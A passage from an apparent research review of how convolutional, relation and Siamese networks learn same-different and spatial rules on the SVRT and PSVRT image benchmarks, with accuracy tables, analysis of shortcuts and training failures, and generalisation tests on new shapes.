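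| Network | Problem 1 | Problem 5 | Problem 20 | Problem 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| AlexNet with normalised input | 80.1% | 50.0% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation, better of two image sizes | 93.8% | 93.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-18 without skip connections | 98.9% | 99.5% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
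| ResNet-101 | 99.1% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 91.1% |
| DenseNet-201 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 97.5% |
| CorNet-S | 96.9% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 96.9% |

AlexNet and VGG-19 are older designs, from 2012 and 2014. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. CorNet-S, which imitates areas of the visual cortex, has recurrent connections, so the same layers run several times.

The later experiments did not support the idea, suggested by the group's 2019 results, that skip connections made the difference. ResNet-18 did about as well without them. ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 90.8% on problem 21 but hardly changed on the other three problems. CorNet-S depended more on its recurrent connections, and without them its accuracy on problem 21 fell to 88.3%.

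Problem 21 took much longer to learn than problem 1. Messina and colleagues recorded when each network first reached 90% accuracy on validation images. On problem 1, ResNet-18 did so within 200,000 training images, or half a pass through the training set. On problem 21, it needed 7 million images, counting repeats, or 17.5 passes.

Networks trained on one problem were also tested on others. Those trained on problem 1 scored only 51% to 53% on problem 21, which is unsurprising because their training had never required matching shapes of different sizes or orientations. Networks trained on problem 21 scored 92% to 99% on problem 1, but only 51% to 63% on problem 5, which has four shapes instead of two.

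The same networks scored 88% to 97% on problem 20, where one shape is the mirror image of the other. Problem 21 contains no mirrored copies, so a network that had learned to match outlines exactly, allowing only for size and rotation, should classify most mirror images as different. These networks did not, so they may have been comparing coarser features that reflection does not change, such as the number of corners or elongation. Their training would not have discouraged this, because the "different" shapes in problem 21 rarely resemble each other.

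### A pretrained ResNet-50 on all 23 problems

Funke and colleagues trained on every problem in the test with far fewer images. They fine-tuned all the weights of their ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. They also flipped training images at random, which adds variety without affecting any of the rules.

For each problem, the network trained on 100, 1,000 or 28,000 images. It made 2,800 passes through the smallest set, 280 through the middle one and 10 through the largest, so it always processed 280,000 images, counting repeats. Differences between the three conditions therefore reflect the variety of the images, not the length of training.

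With 28,000 images, the network's lowest score on any problem was 93%, on problem 20. The individual scores, which Stabinger and colleagues again read off a graph, average 99% on the same-different problems and almost 100% on the spatial-relation ones. With 1,000 images the averages were 79% and 99%, and with 100 images they were 63% and 90%. There was still a gap between the two families, but it was visible only with the smaller training sets.

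Funke and colleagues used the result to question whether same-different problems require feedback, an argument discussed below with the studies of people. Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks*, were more sceptical about what the network had learned, arguing that the high scores probably reflect weaknesses in the SVRT's images, including the lack of near misses described earlier. The success on mirrored shapes that Messina and colleagues reported fits this explanation, though they tested different networks.

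### Three problems across the studies

Stabinger and colleagues compare these results in a table in their 2021 review. The version here adds the ResNet-18 from Messina and colleagues and covers problem 2 (near the middle or the edge), problem 1 (identical shapes) and problem 21 (a scaled and turned copy).

| Published | Learner | Starting weights | Training images | Problem 2 | Problem 1 | Problem 21 |
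|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Boosting | Not applicable | 10,000 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 2016 | LeNet | Random | 40,000 | 100% | 57% | 51% |
| 2016 | GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 40,000 | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| 2018 | Best of nine small networks | Random | 1,000,000 | 100% | 62% | 59% |
| 2021 | ResNet-18 | Random | 400,000 | Not tested | 99% | 96% |
| 2021 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 100 | 100% | 59% | 51% |
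| 2021 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1,000 | 100% | 88% | 70% |
| 2021 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 28,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 2011 | People (converted scores) | Not applicable | At most 35 | 100% | 98% | 83% |

Problem 2 was easy for every learner, including a network trained on 100 images. Boosting with Fourier features had nearly solved problem 1 in 2011, but the convolutional networks of 2016 and 2018 did far worse on it. No learner passed 60% accuracy on problem 21 until researchers tested the deeper networks.

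The scores for people are estimates of the group's mean accuracy, as the Stabinger and colleagues preprint correctly describes them. The published review incorrectly describes them as the percentage of people who solved each problem. On problem 21, 13 of the 20 participants succeeded, which is 65%, but the table gives 83%. The 83% comes from the 2016 conversion described earlier, which gives (13 + 7/2)/20 = 82.5%.

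This affects Messina and colleagues' claim that their networks reached "super-human" performance on problems 1, 5 and 21. On problem 21, they compare a network's accuracy of up to 97.5% with 83% for people. But the 83% reflects how many people found the rule within 35 images, and a network trained on 400,000 images has not outperformed people at learning the rule from so few.

### Why the early networks stayed at chance

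On problem 1, GoogLeNet scored 50% and ResNet-50 scored 100%. Neither pretraining nor the size of the training set can explain the difference, because both networks started with ImageNet weights and GoogLeNet had more training images.

Across all of Messina and colleagues' experiments with AlexNet and VGG-19, 23 of the 28 scores are exactly 50.0%. If a network guessed at random on the 100,000 test images, its score would have a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points and would round to 50.0% only about a quarter of the time, so 23 such scores are very unlikely to come from guessing. These networks almost certainly gave the same answer to every image. Their training had failed to get started, rather than stalling after they had learned part of a rule.

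Small technical changes were sometimes enough for a network to start learning. When Messina and colleagues normalised AlexNet's input by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, its accuracy rose from chance to between 76% and 84% on three of the four problems. Batch normalisation, which similarly rescales the signals between layers during training, raised VGG-19's accuracy from chance to over 93% on problems 1 and 5 at one of the two image sizes.

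ResNets, DenseNets and CorNet-S all include batch normalisation. The original LeNet and GoogLeNet do not, and Kim and colleagues do not mention it in describing their nine networks. Some of the early networks may therefore have failed because they were hard to train, rather than because they could not represent the rule. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations in Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test* also warns that a poor score may be due to parameter choices or the training strategy.

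Normalisation is probably not the whole explanation. VGG-19 stayed at chance on problems 20 and 21 even with it, and AlexNet stayed at chance on problem 5. A more direct test would remove batch normalisation from a ResNet that had learned these problems, but Messina and colleagues removed only skip and recurrent connections.

### ResNets trained from scratch

Vaishnav and colleagues trained ResNets of 18, 50 and 152 layers on each problem, using 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 or 120,000 images. For every combination, they trained three networks with different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on validation images.

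ResNet-50 did well on problems 2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 11 and 18 with only 500 training images. Problem 21 required the most, at 120,000. These figures are approximate. The smallest training set had 500 images, so the first group of problems may need fewer. No size between 15,000 and 120,000 was tested, so the true requirement for problem 21 could lie anywhere in that range.

Networks with larger training sets also trained for longer. Every network made 100 passes through its images, so one with 500 images processed 50,000 in total and one with 120,000 processed 12 million. Some of the benefit of a larger set in Vaishnav and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from extra training rather than extra variety. Funke and colleagues had kept the total number of images processed constant.

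### Grouping problems by how networks learn them

Vaishnav and colleagues then used the scores to classify the problems. This approach ignores the wording of the rules and puts two problems together if networks find them hard under the same conditions. It works as follows:

1. Each problem gets a list of 15 accuracies, one for each combination of three depths and five training-set sizes.
2. Every problem starts as a group of its own.
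3. The algorithm merges the two groups whose lists are most alike, and repeats this until a single group remains.
4. The order of the merges forms a tree, whose main branches are the proposed families.

To choose which groups to merge, they used Ward's method. For two groups A and B, it calculates the cost

|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²,

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of problems in the groups, m_A and m_B are their average lists, and ‖m_A − m_B‖² is the sum of the squared differences between those lists. The pair with the lowest cost merges first.

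If the networks score 100% on one problem in all 15 conditions and 95% on another, the squared differences add up to 15 × 0.05² = 0.0375. The penalty for merging the two problems is half that, about 0.019. If the second problem's scores were all 50%, the penalty would be 1.875, a hundred times as large.

The tree first divides into a mostly spatial-relation branch and a mostly same-different branch, much like the division of 2018. Each branch then divides again:

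- **Easier spatial-relation problems** include 2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 11 and 18. Most have simple rules about touching, enclosure or layout.
- **Harder spatial-relation problems** include 9, 12 and 23, in which a learner has to pick out shapes by size before judging their positions. Problem 15 also falls here.
- **Easier same-different problems** include 1, 5, 6, 13, 17, 19 and 20.
- **Harder same-different problems** are 7 and 21.

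Vaishnav and colleagues attribute the finer divisions to the number of relations in each rule, with more relations making a problem harder. This explanation fits the spatial-relation problems fairly well but fits problem 21 less well. Problem 21 has only two shapes and one comparison, yet it is harder than problem 6, where a learner has to match two pairs and compare their distances. Their claim that both problems in the hardest group involve transforming shapes is true of problem 21 but not of problem 7, which only requires telling whether six shapes form three identical pairs or two identical triplets.

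Ward's method produces a tree from any set of scores, even if difficulty rises smoothly from problem to problem. The groups are a useful summary of how these ResNets learned, but other networks can rank the problems differently. For example, Problem 20 is in the easier same-different group here, but it had the lowest score in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in Funke and colleagues' experiment with 28,000 images.

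#### Problems 6 and 17

The clustering moved problems 6 and 17 from the spatial-relation group, where Kim and colleagues had put them, to the same-different group. Vaishnav and colleagues suggest that their deeper networks and smaller training sets revealed a difficulty that training on a million images had hidden. Funke and colleagues' results also indicate that these problems take more images than most spatial ones. With 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 scored 71% on problem 6, 83% on problem 17, and at least 96% on every spatial-relation problem.

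The networks may have learned slowly because comparing several distances precisely is hard, rather than because they were comparing shapes. In 2016, LeNet and GoogLeNet did about as well on these problems when all the shapes were identical. Repeating that test with a ResNet would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

#### The suspected shortcut in problem 15

Problem 15, by contrast, has a rule about sameness, but the ResNets learned it the way they learned the harder spatial-relation problems. This is why Vaishnav and colleagues suspect that the networks used the square-outline shortcut described earlier.

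Some evidence supports the idea of a shortcut. After training on only 100 images, Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 86% on problem 15, compared with 59% on problem 1 and 70% on problem 22, where the task is to decide whether three shapes in a row are identical.

But the older networks' results suggest that the square outline is not the cue. In problem 10, the task is to tell whether four shapes form a square, and LeNet scored 99%. If problem 15 had an equally plain cue, LeNet should have learned to use it, but it scored 52%. Kim and colleagues' best network scored 100% on problem 10 and only 68% on problem 15. Any shortcut in problem 15 must be too subtle for these networks to have learned.

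### Depth, pretraining and the number of images

Extra depth helps, but beyond 18 layers it seems to matter mainly when training images are scarce. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the six-layer networks did better than the two-layer ones on same-different problems, even with a million images. With 500 images, Vaishnav and colleagues found that an 18-layer ResNet could learn problems 2, 3, 4 and 11, while problems 9, 12, 15 and 23 required 152 layers. With 400,000 images, Messina and colleagues' ResNet-18 did about as well as ResNet-101 on problems 1 and 20 and better on problems 5 and 21.

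Pretraining reduces the number of images a network needs, but a network can succeed without it. When Funke and colleagues repeated their experiment with random starting weights, accuracy fell only slightly on all but one of the spatial-relation problems and fell more on the same-different ones. In the 2021 experiments, CorNet-S started from random weights and scored between 95% and 97% on all four problems. The same design had also succeeded in the 2019 study, but Stabinger and colleagues' table lists that version as pretrained on ImageNet.

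Vaishnav and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps by familiarising a network with the images or by teaching it something about the rules. They took 5,000 images from each of the 23 problems and shuffled the labels, so that no rule connected the images to the answers. A ResNet-50 trained on this set could succeed only by memorising images, and doing so required it to learn filters suited to SVRT shapes. They then froze those filters and trained only the final classification layers on each problem with its correct labels.

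This network did better than one pretrained on ImageNet and one trained from scratch, so familiarity with the shapes helps. But none of the three networks fully learned problems 7 and 21, even with 15,000 images. Vaishnav and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in these two problems is finding the rule. This is less certain because the filters were frozen, so the final layers could use only the comparisons that the earlier layers already made. A network that could adjust all its weights after the same pretraining might have done better.

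Convolutional networks therefore need very large training sets for the SVRT only under certain conditions. A ResNet-50 that starts from random weights needs more than 15,000 images for problems 7 and 21. With ImageNet pretraining, 28,000 images are enough for at least 93% accuracy on every problem, and 1,000 are enough for at least 96% on 15 of them. The other eight (1, 5, 6, 7, 17, 19, 20 and 21) need between 1,000 and 28,000 images to pass 90%.

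None of these experiments shows that networks need hundreds of thousands of training images. Stabinger and colleagues write that Messina's group "had to use 400,000 training images", but that group's 2021 paper reports no attempt with fewer. The networks in the 2018 study failed on the same-different problems even with a million images, so that study doesn't establish a requirement either.

All these counts exclude the labelled images that researchers used to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Funke and colleagues used 5,600 of these per problem, and Vaishnav and colleagues used 40,000. A network described as learning from 500 images therefore benefited indirectly from many more.

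## Controlled images that separate the rule from the picture

In the experiments so far, networks needed more training images for same-different problems than for spatial-relation problems. The SVRT cannot show that the rules alone cause this gap, because its pictures change along with the rule. Kim and colleagues therefore created a second set of images, parametric SVRT (PSVRT), in which every picture can be used with both kinds of rule.

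### Two faults in the SVRT as a measuring instrument

The first fault Kim and colleagues found in the SVRT is that each problem has its own kind of picture. Problem 1 shows two shapes of equal size, problem 2 a small shape inside a large one, and problem 9 three shapes in a row. When a network does better on one problem than another, the difference could come from the rule or from the number, size or layout of the shapes.

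The second fault is that nobody can measure how varied a problem's images are, so an experimenter can't increase the variety by a known amount while keeping the rule fixed. Kim and colleagues wanted to do this to tell whether a network learns a rule or stores typical examples. More varied images should make little difference to a network that has learned the rule, but they should be harder for one that stores examples.

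### How the program makes a PSVRT image

The items in PSVRT are small squares of random black and white pixels on a plain background. Three numbers control the images: each item measures m × m pixels, the image measures n × n pixels, and there are k items. The program works as follows:

1. It picks "same" or "different", and "horizontal" or "vertical", with all four combinations equally likely.
2. It draws the first item at random from the 2^(m²) possible patterns.
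3. For a "same" image, it makes between 1 and k − 1 exact copies of that item. For a "different" image, it makes none.
4. It draws new patterns, all different, until there are k items.
5. It places the items at random in an arrangement that fits the second label, with at least one background pixel between them.

An image counts as "same" if at least two of its items are identical. An image with two items counts as horizontal if the line joining their centres is tilted by less than 45°, and vertical if it is tilted by more. With three or more items, the program averages the tilt over all pairs.

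Every image therefore has two labels, and neither predicts the other. Kim and colleagues could train one network on the same-different labels and another on the horizontal-vertical labels, using the same kind of images for both.

### Twenty million images per run

Kim and colleagues first found a network that could learn both rules with m = 4, n = 60 and k = 2. It had four convolutional layers, beginning with eight 4 × 4 filters, and three fully connected layers of 256 units. They then trained it from scratch with other settings, varying m from 3 to 7, n from 30 to 180, and k from 2 to 6, one at a time. The input was always 180 × 180 pixels, with smaller images centred on a blank field, so the number of weights stayed constant.

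Each run used 20 million images, and each setting had ten runs with different random starting weights. The researchers recorded the accuracy every 200,000 images and averaged the readings to get the area under the learning curve (ALC). If accuracy jumps from 50% to a final level a after a fraction t of the run, then

ALC = 0.5t + a(1 − t).

A run that stays at chance has an ALC of 0.5, and one that jumps to 100% accuracy after 2 million images has an ALC of 0.95. Because the measure combines speed and final accuracy, an ALC of 0.8 could mean either a jump to 100% after 8 million images or an immediate jump to 80% with no further progress.

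Kim and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 55%. They averaged the ALC over successful runs only and counted the failures separately, so the average can be high even when many runs failed.

### Only the same-different rule became harder

On the horizontal-vertical rule, accuracy began rising immediately in every run and soon approached 100%, whatever the settings. On the same-different rule, accuracy in successful runs typically stayed at chance for a time, then rose suddenly and levelled off. In the other runs, it never rose above chance.

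| Change | Effect on the same-different rule |
|---|---|
| Larger items (m from 3 to 7) | No clear effect |
| Larger images (n from 30 to 180) | Lower final accuracy, and more than half of the runs failed once n exceeded 60 |
| More items (k from 2 to 6) | Lower final accuracy |
| A wider network, with twice the filters and four times the fully connected units | Generally higher accuracy in successful runs, but more failed runs |
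| A deeper network, with twice the convolutional layers | Generally higher accuracy in successful runs, but more failed runs |

As n or k increased, the average ALC of the successful runs fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. Neither larger network changed the overall trend.

This experiment removes the SVRT's first fault. Both rules used the same images, so the number, size and layout of the items cannot explain why one rule was harder. But the result doesn't show that every spatial relation is easier than sameness, because the experiment tested only one spatial rule, and an easy one. A learner can tell horizontal from vertical in an image too blurred to show the patterns.

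Changing m had no effect, which shows that the networks were not memorising individual items. There are 512 possible items when m = 3, 65,536 when m = 4, and about 563 trillion when m = 7. A network that stored patterns would have done much worse as this number grew.

### The arithmetic of subtraction templates

Kim and colleagues used these results to support the subtraction-template hypothesis, in which identical items cancel in a filter's positive and negative regions. A template works for any pattern, so m should matter little. But it works for only one displacement (the horizontal and vertical distance between the two items), so n should matter a lot.

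An item of width m can occupy n − m + 1 positions along each side of the image. Its horizontal distance from another item can therefore take 2(n − m) + 1 values, counting left and right separately. The same is true vertically, so the number of displacements is

(2(n − m) + 1)².

With m = 4, this gives 113² = 12,769 displacements at n = 60 and 353² = 124,609 at n = 180. Some of these are impossible because the items would overlap or touch, and one template can serve two opposite displacements. A network would therefore need 6,344 templates at n = 60 and 62,264 at n = 180 if each template fitted only one such pair.

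Tripling the width of the image therefore increases the number of templates almost tenfold. Ricci and colleagues say the number of arrangements grows exponentially, but with two items it grows as a power of n. The number of displacements grows roughly as n², and the number of ways to place both items roughly as n⁴.

These figures are upper estimates of what a network needs. The pooling layers shrink the map from 180 positions across to about 11 before the fully connected layers, so a unit in those layers could cover many similar displacements. Pooling also makes alignment less precise, which may make it harder to tell whether two patterns match exactly.

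### The number of items and the number of white pixels

The hypothesis also predicts that k should have almost no effect. An image is "same" if any two items match, so the templates that work for two items should also work for six. But accuracy did fall as k increased. Kim and colleagues call the effect comparatively weak and don't explain it. (In their review, Stabinger and colleagues write that the number of patches did not seem to affect the achievable accuracy, which doesn't match the reported results.)

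One possible explanation is a flaw that Stabinger and colleagues found in PSVRT. The program does not give different items the same number of white pixels, so a network can often tell them apart by comparing their white-pixel counts. Two random 4 × 4 patterns have equal counts only 14% of the time. A network that compared only these counts would be right about every "same" image and 86% of the "different" ones, or 93% overall. Its accuracy would be about 91% with m = 3 and 96% with m = 7, which fits the small effect of item size.

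With six items, this method works much less well, because there are 15 pairs to compare and the chance that six different 4 × 4 patterns all have different totals is only about 7%. A network that answered "same" whenever two totals matched would score about 53%. It could do better by looking for larger groups of equal totals, because a "same" image can contain up to six copies. Even so, templates that compare only totals would lose accuracy as k increased, while exact templates would not.

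The networks probably did not rely on totals alone. An ALC of about 0.95 means the most successful networks exceeded 93%, because an average accuracy cannot be higher than the best accuracy in the run. A convolutional filter can also compare patterns exactly. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* gives the example of a filter with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With these weights, every pattern of black and white pixels produces a different total, so equal totals mean identical patterns.

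Stabinger and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with items that have equal numbers of white pixels. This would show how much of the networks' success, and how much of the effect of k, came from comparing pixel counts.

### Templates in the weights of a trained network

Kim and colleagues inferred the templates from learning curves. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, looked for similar structures in the weights of trained networks. They used simpler networks with one layer of hidden units, each connected to every pixel.

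A subtraction template cannot do the whole job by itself, because it also gives zero when both of its regions are blank. Tong and Pehlevan first worked out by hand a solution that avoids this problem. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the values in the two items, four hidden units are enough to compute

|s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|,

where ρ is a positive weight. The network answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical items the second term disappears, leaving 2|s₁|. For different items, the second term usually makes the result negative if ρ is large. When the values follow a normal distribution, the chance of a correct "different" answer is (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10.

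The second term acts as a subtraction template because its weights for the two items are equal and opposite. This hand-made version compares only totals, but a trained network can have many such units with different weights. Tong and Pehlevan found a similar structure in networks trained on PSVRT, where some weights matched across the two items and others were opposite.

They also found that the effect of image size depended on how the network learned. In rich learning, the hidden units change substantially during training. Networks trained this way classified patterns that were not in their training data, and did equally well at every image size tested. In lazy learning, the hidden units stay close to their random starting values, so the network relies on roughly the features it started with. The accuracy of these networks fell as the images grew.

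This shows that larger images do not necessarily make the same-different rule harder, but Tong and Pehlevan's version of PSVRT was much easier than the original. Its items always lay on a grid, usually five squares wide, which allows only 300 pairs of positions, compared with about 5 million in the original PSVRT with m = 4 and n = 60. The hand-made solution uses four hidden units per pair, so it would need 1,200 for all 300 pairs. The trained networks had between 1,024 and 4,096 hidden units, so they could have learned separate templates for most or all of the arrangements.

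### Lack of capacity or failed training

A network can fail a task because it lacks capacity, meaning that no setting of its weights would solve the task, or because optimisation fails, meaning that training does not find a good setting. Kim and colleagues concluded that visual relations can quickly exceed the capacity of feedforward networks, but the runs in which their networks performed at chance point more towards a failure of optimisation.

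Identical networks, trained with the same settings on the same kind of images, often succeeded from one random start and failed from another. Whenever at least one run succeeded, the network evidently had enough capacity to do better than chance. The larger networks failed more often, whereas a shortage of capacity would have made them fail less often.

A shortage of images is also unlikely to have caused the failed runs. At n = 180, each displacement would occur about 160 times in 20 million images if all were equally common. But the network trained on 50 images at a time, so each would appear only about once in 2,500 updates. Early in training, the small improvements for one displacement may be lost among changes made for others. This might explain why larger images led to more failed runs, but Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

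General-purpose networks initially stayed at 50% accuracy on a similar task with pentominoes, which are shapes made of five squares joined along their edges. The researchers blamed local minima, where no small change to the weights improves the result. *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) describes a complete solution that uses batch normalisation, a different activation function f, and two newer methods, Xavier initialisation for setting the initial weights and the Adam optimiser for adjusting them. Kim and colleagues already used both of these methods, but their descriptions of the ordinary convolutional networks don't mention batch normalisation. Tong and Pehlevan's networks also learned a two-shape version of the task when learning was rich enough.

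Training on easier images first can help. Stabinger and a colleague tested pretrained networks on computer-generated pictures of chessboards with red pawns. One task was to decide whether the pawns on two boards were in the same positions. When only one pawn was out of place, the networks could learn the task only if they had first learned easier versions, so they had the capacity for it even though direct training failed. This method had limits, since GoogLeNet stayed at chance on the two-board task whenever the camera angle varied.

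*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* provides a closer comparison because it tests two training methods on the same images, using the architectures from Kim and colleagues' SVRT experiment. After ordinary training on about 100,000 images from ten same-different tasks, the networks performed near chance on most of the tasks. These networks had batch normalisation, so it was not enough on its own for them to learn those tasks.

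In meta-learning, by contrast, the network practises on 4 to 10 labelled images from one task before answering questions about three more. If θ stands for its starting weights, L for its loss on the practice images and α for the size of the adjustment, its weights after practice are

φ = θ − α∇L(θ).

Training changes θ so that the adjusted weights φ give good answers. With this method, the network with six convolutional layers reached almost perfect accuracy on new images from all ten tasks, while the two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them. The six-layer network therefore had enough capacity. Its comparison with the network that was not meta-trained is not quite equal, though, because only the meta-trained network received labelled practice images before each set of test questions.

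Capacity may still explain the lower final accuracy of successful PSVRT runs, since larger networks generally improved it. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* makes a theoretical case for such a limit. It considers images of 224 × 224 pixels in which the network has to decide whether at least half of the 8 × 8 patches are identical. If the convolutional layers turn each patch into a number, the remaining layers can find matches by sorting the numbers. By the preprint's formula, sorting x numbers with a network of depth d takes

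2d × 1.5x × x

weights. A network that knows where the patches are has at most 784 numbers to sort and needs about 18 million weights. One that does not know has to sort a number for each of 46,656 positions. The preprint puts the requirement at 65 billion weights, but that is the result for a depth of 10. With the stated depth of 16, the formula gives about 104 billion.

This argument has little bearing on PSVRT images with two items, because it assumes that the network sorts the numbers and it covers images with hundreds of patches. The preprint also acknowledges that smaller networks might solve the task, though it suggests they would do so mainly by memorisation.

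### What training accuracy can show

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images and had no separate test set, but their program kept generating new images. With m = 4, n = 60 and k = 2, there are about 338 billion possible "same" images, and a run used about 10 million. Hardly any would appear twice, so a network could not score well by memorising them. The training accuracy was therefore, in effect, accuracy on an in-distribution test.

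It also means that the networks that performed at chance had not learned the training task, so their failure was not overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but poorly on new ones.

However, the measure cannot show what a successful network has learned. A rule can be harder to discover in larger images and still be general once a network has learned it, although Kim and colleagues argue that a network that learned the rule should learn it equally easily from small and large images. Funke and colleagues point out that the experiments show only that same-different tasks are harder for these networks to learn. A more direct test of the template hypothesis would be to train a network without some displacements and then test it on them. A network with a separate template for each displacement should fail on the missing ones.

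### Relation networks

Kim and colleagues then tested a relation network, which is designed to compare parts of an image. A convolutional network first produces a list of features for each location on a coarse grid. A second network, g, processes every pair of locations, and a third network, f, uses the sum of the results to give the answer:

answer = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ)),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the features at two locations. The original work calls these locations "objects", but a location can contain part of an item, several items or only background.

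Relation networks had done well on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about simple coloured shapes. Its two shapes and six colours give only 12 possible items. Kim and colleagues made 12 versions of the training images, leaving out a different combination each time. In one version, the network saw cyan circles and green squares but never a cyan square. Each image showed two items, and the network had to decide whether they matched in both shape and colour.

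Average training accuracy passed 80% within 50,000 images and rose to about 90%. On images with the colour and shape combination left out of training, average accuracy stayed at chance. The training images had included that colour and that shape separately, but the network did not apply the rule when they appeared together.

The relation network could fit the training images without learning a general rule. The 11 items form only 66 possible pairs, 11 of them identical, so the network could learn the answer for each pair. The experiment shows that success on Sort-of-CLEVR does not require an abstract idea of sameness, but it leaves open whether a relation network could learn one from more varied items.

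Kim and colleagues used PSVRT to provide that variety. They tested a larger relation network, keeping m = 4 and k = 2 and increasing n from 30 to 180. As with the ordinary convolutional network, performance fell and more runs failed as the images grew, until all ten runs failed at n = 180. They attribute this to the large, overlapping areas that the grid locations cover. If two items fall within one location's area, comparing pairs of locations does not separate them.

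### Giving the network each item separately

In their last experiment, Kim and colleagues split each PSVRT picture into separate images, each containing one item in its original position. Identical copies of a convolutional network, called channels, each processed one image, and a shared set of fully connected layers compared the results. Researchers call this design a Siamese network.

It learned both rules within 5 million images at every image size, and its performance barely fell as the images grew. In informal tests, even versions with a single convolutional layer learned the same-different rule much faster than the ordinary network.

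The items' positions varied as much as before, so the network still had to recognise a pattern in different places. But each channel could discard the position and pass on only a description of the pattern. The final layers then had to compare two descriptions, so the number of possible displacements between the items no longer mattered.

The Siamese network succeeded with the same convolutional and pooling layers as the ordinary network. This rules out the explanation that the ordinary network failed because pooling discarded the fine spatial detail needed to compare the patterns.

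Kim and colleagues present the Siamese network as a demonstration of what separating objects can achieve. They don't present it as a solution to visual reasoning, because they separated the objects for the network. They suggest that brains separate objects through feedback such as attention, a claim discussed below with the studies of people. Stabinger and colleagues' objection to PSVRT also applies here, because comparing white-pixel totals is especially easy when each item has its own channel.

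*Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* reports a similar but smaller benefit for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each image contained three 3 × 3 patterns, and the network had to decide whether two of them matched. It needed about 3 million training images to reach 98% accuracy when all three patterns were in one ordinary image, but about 500,000 when each pattern was in a separate colour channel. The researchers did not try to keep test images out of the training set, and they suspect that the network relied mainly on memorisation. When they limited training to 50,000 images, its accuracy on validation images was only about 60%.

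## Tests on shapes the network has not seen

A ResNet scores nearly 100% on new images from problem 1, but the same program drew its training images, so it could be using a shortcut. For example, comparing the number of sharp corners might be enough for those outlines, but it would not help a network tell two rectangles apart.

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) tested for this by keeping the rule of problem 1 and changing the shapes.

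### What would count as the abstract relation

Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, argue that a network that has learned an abstract representation of "same" and "different" should be highly accurate on every kind of shape. It should not need labelled examples of the new shapes, because a network that receives them may be learning a new task instead of applying a rule it has already learned.

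A failure counts against a network only if the network can detect the difference between the shapes and its training has established what "same" means. Training on Problem 1 does not establish whether a shape and its mirror image count as the same, because the problem almost never pairs them.

### Nine altered versions of problem 1

Puebla and Bowers wrote a separate generator for each of nine kinds of shape. In every set, a "same" image contains two exact copies of a shape at different positions. The last column of the table gives the results of a ResNet-50 trained only on the original problem 1.

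| Set | Shapes | "Different" pair | ResNet-50 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Uneven polygons | Drawn separately | 0.8 or above |
| Regular | Regular polygons | Drawn separately | 0.8 or above |
| Open | Uneven polygons with one side missing | Drawn separately | 0.8 or above |
| Wider line | Uneven polygons with lines two pixels wide instead of one | Drawn separately | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons | A polygon and a copy cut into displaced pieces | 0.7 to 0.8 |
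| Random colour | Uneven polygons, with a random line colour in each image | Drawn separately | 0.7 or below |
| Filled | Uneven polygons in solid black | Drawn separately | 0.7 or below |
| Lines | Bent lines, each made of two joined open squares | A line and its mirror image | 0.7 or below |
| Arrows | Arrows with one or two heads | An arrow and a version with its heads reversed | 0.7 or below |

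The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUC covers every threshold between the two answers, so a threshold that suits only the training images does not lower it. Puebla and Bowers took ten copies of the network pretrained on ImageNet and trained each on 28,000 images. The average AUC on new images from the original problem was above 0.9.

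The filled and random-colour sets provide the clearest evidence that a change of appearance was enough to disrupt the comparison. They differ only in fill or line colour from the irregular set, on which the ResNet did well. Their "different" shapes are no more alike than those in the irregular set, and there are no mirror images to cause confusion.

ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern. ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-50 on wider lines and filled shapes but scored lowest of all on scrambled ones. Pretraining on hand-drawn sketches instead of photographs made little difference, although sketches look more like SVRT outlines. A relation network did better on several sets but also failed on random colours, lines and arrows.

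*Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* later reused the design with four more sets and reported accuracy instead of AUC. A ResNet-50 scored 99.0% on the original images and averaged 68.9% on the 13 altered sets. It scored above 90% only on the irregular and open sets.

### Broader training helped with some shapes

Training only on thin outlines may be too narrow for a network to learn a general concept of sameness, so Puebla and Bowers trained networks on nine of the ten kinds of shape, counting the original, and tested them on the tenth. Results improved on most sets, but every network still had an AUC of 0.7 or below on the lines set, and results on arrows were only slightly better. ResNet-152 also did poorly on scrambled shapes and random colours.

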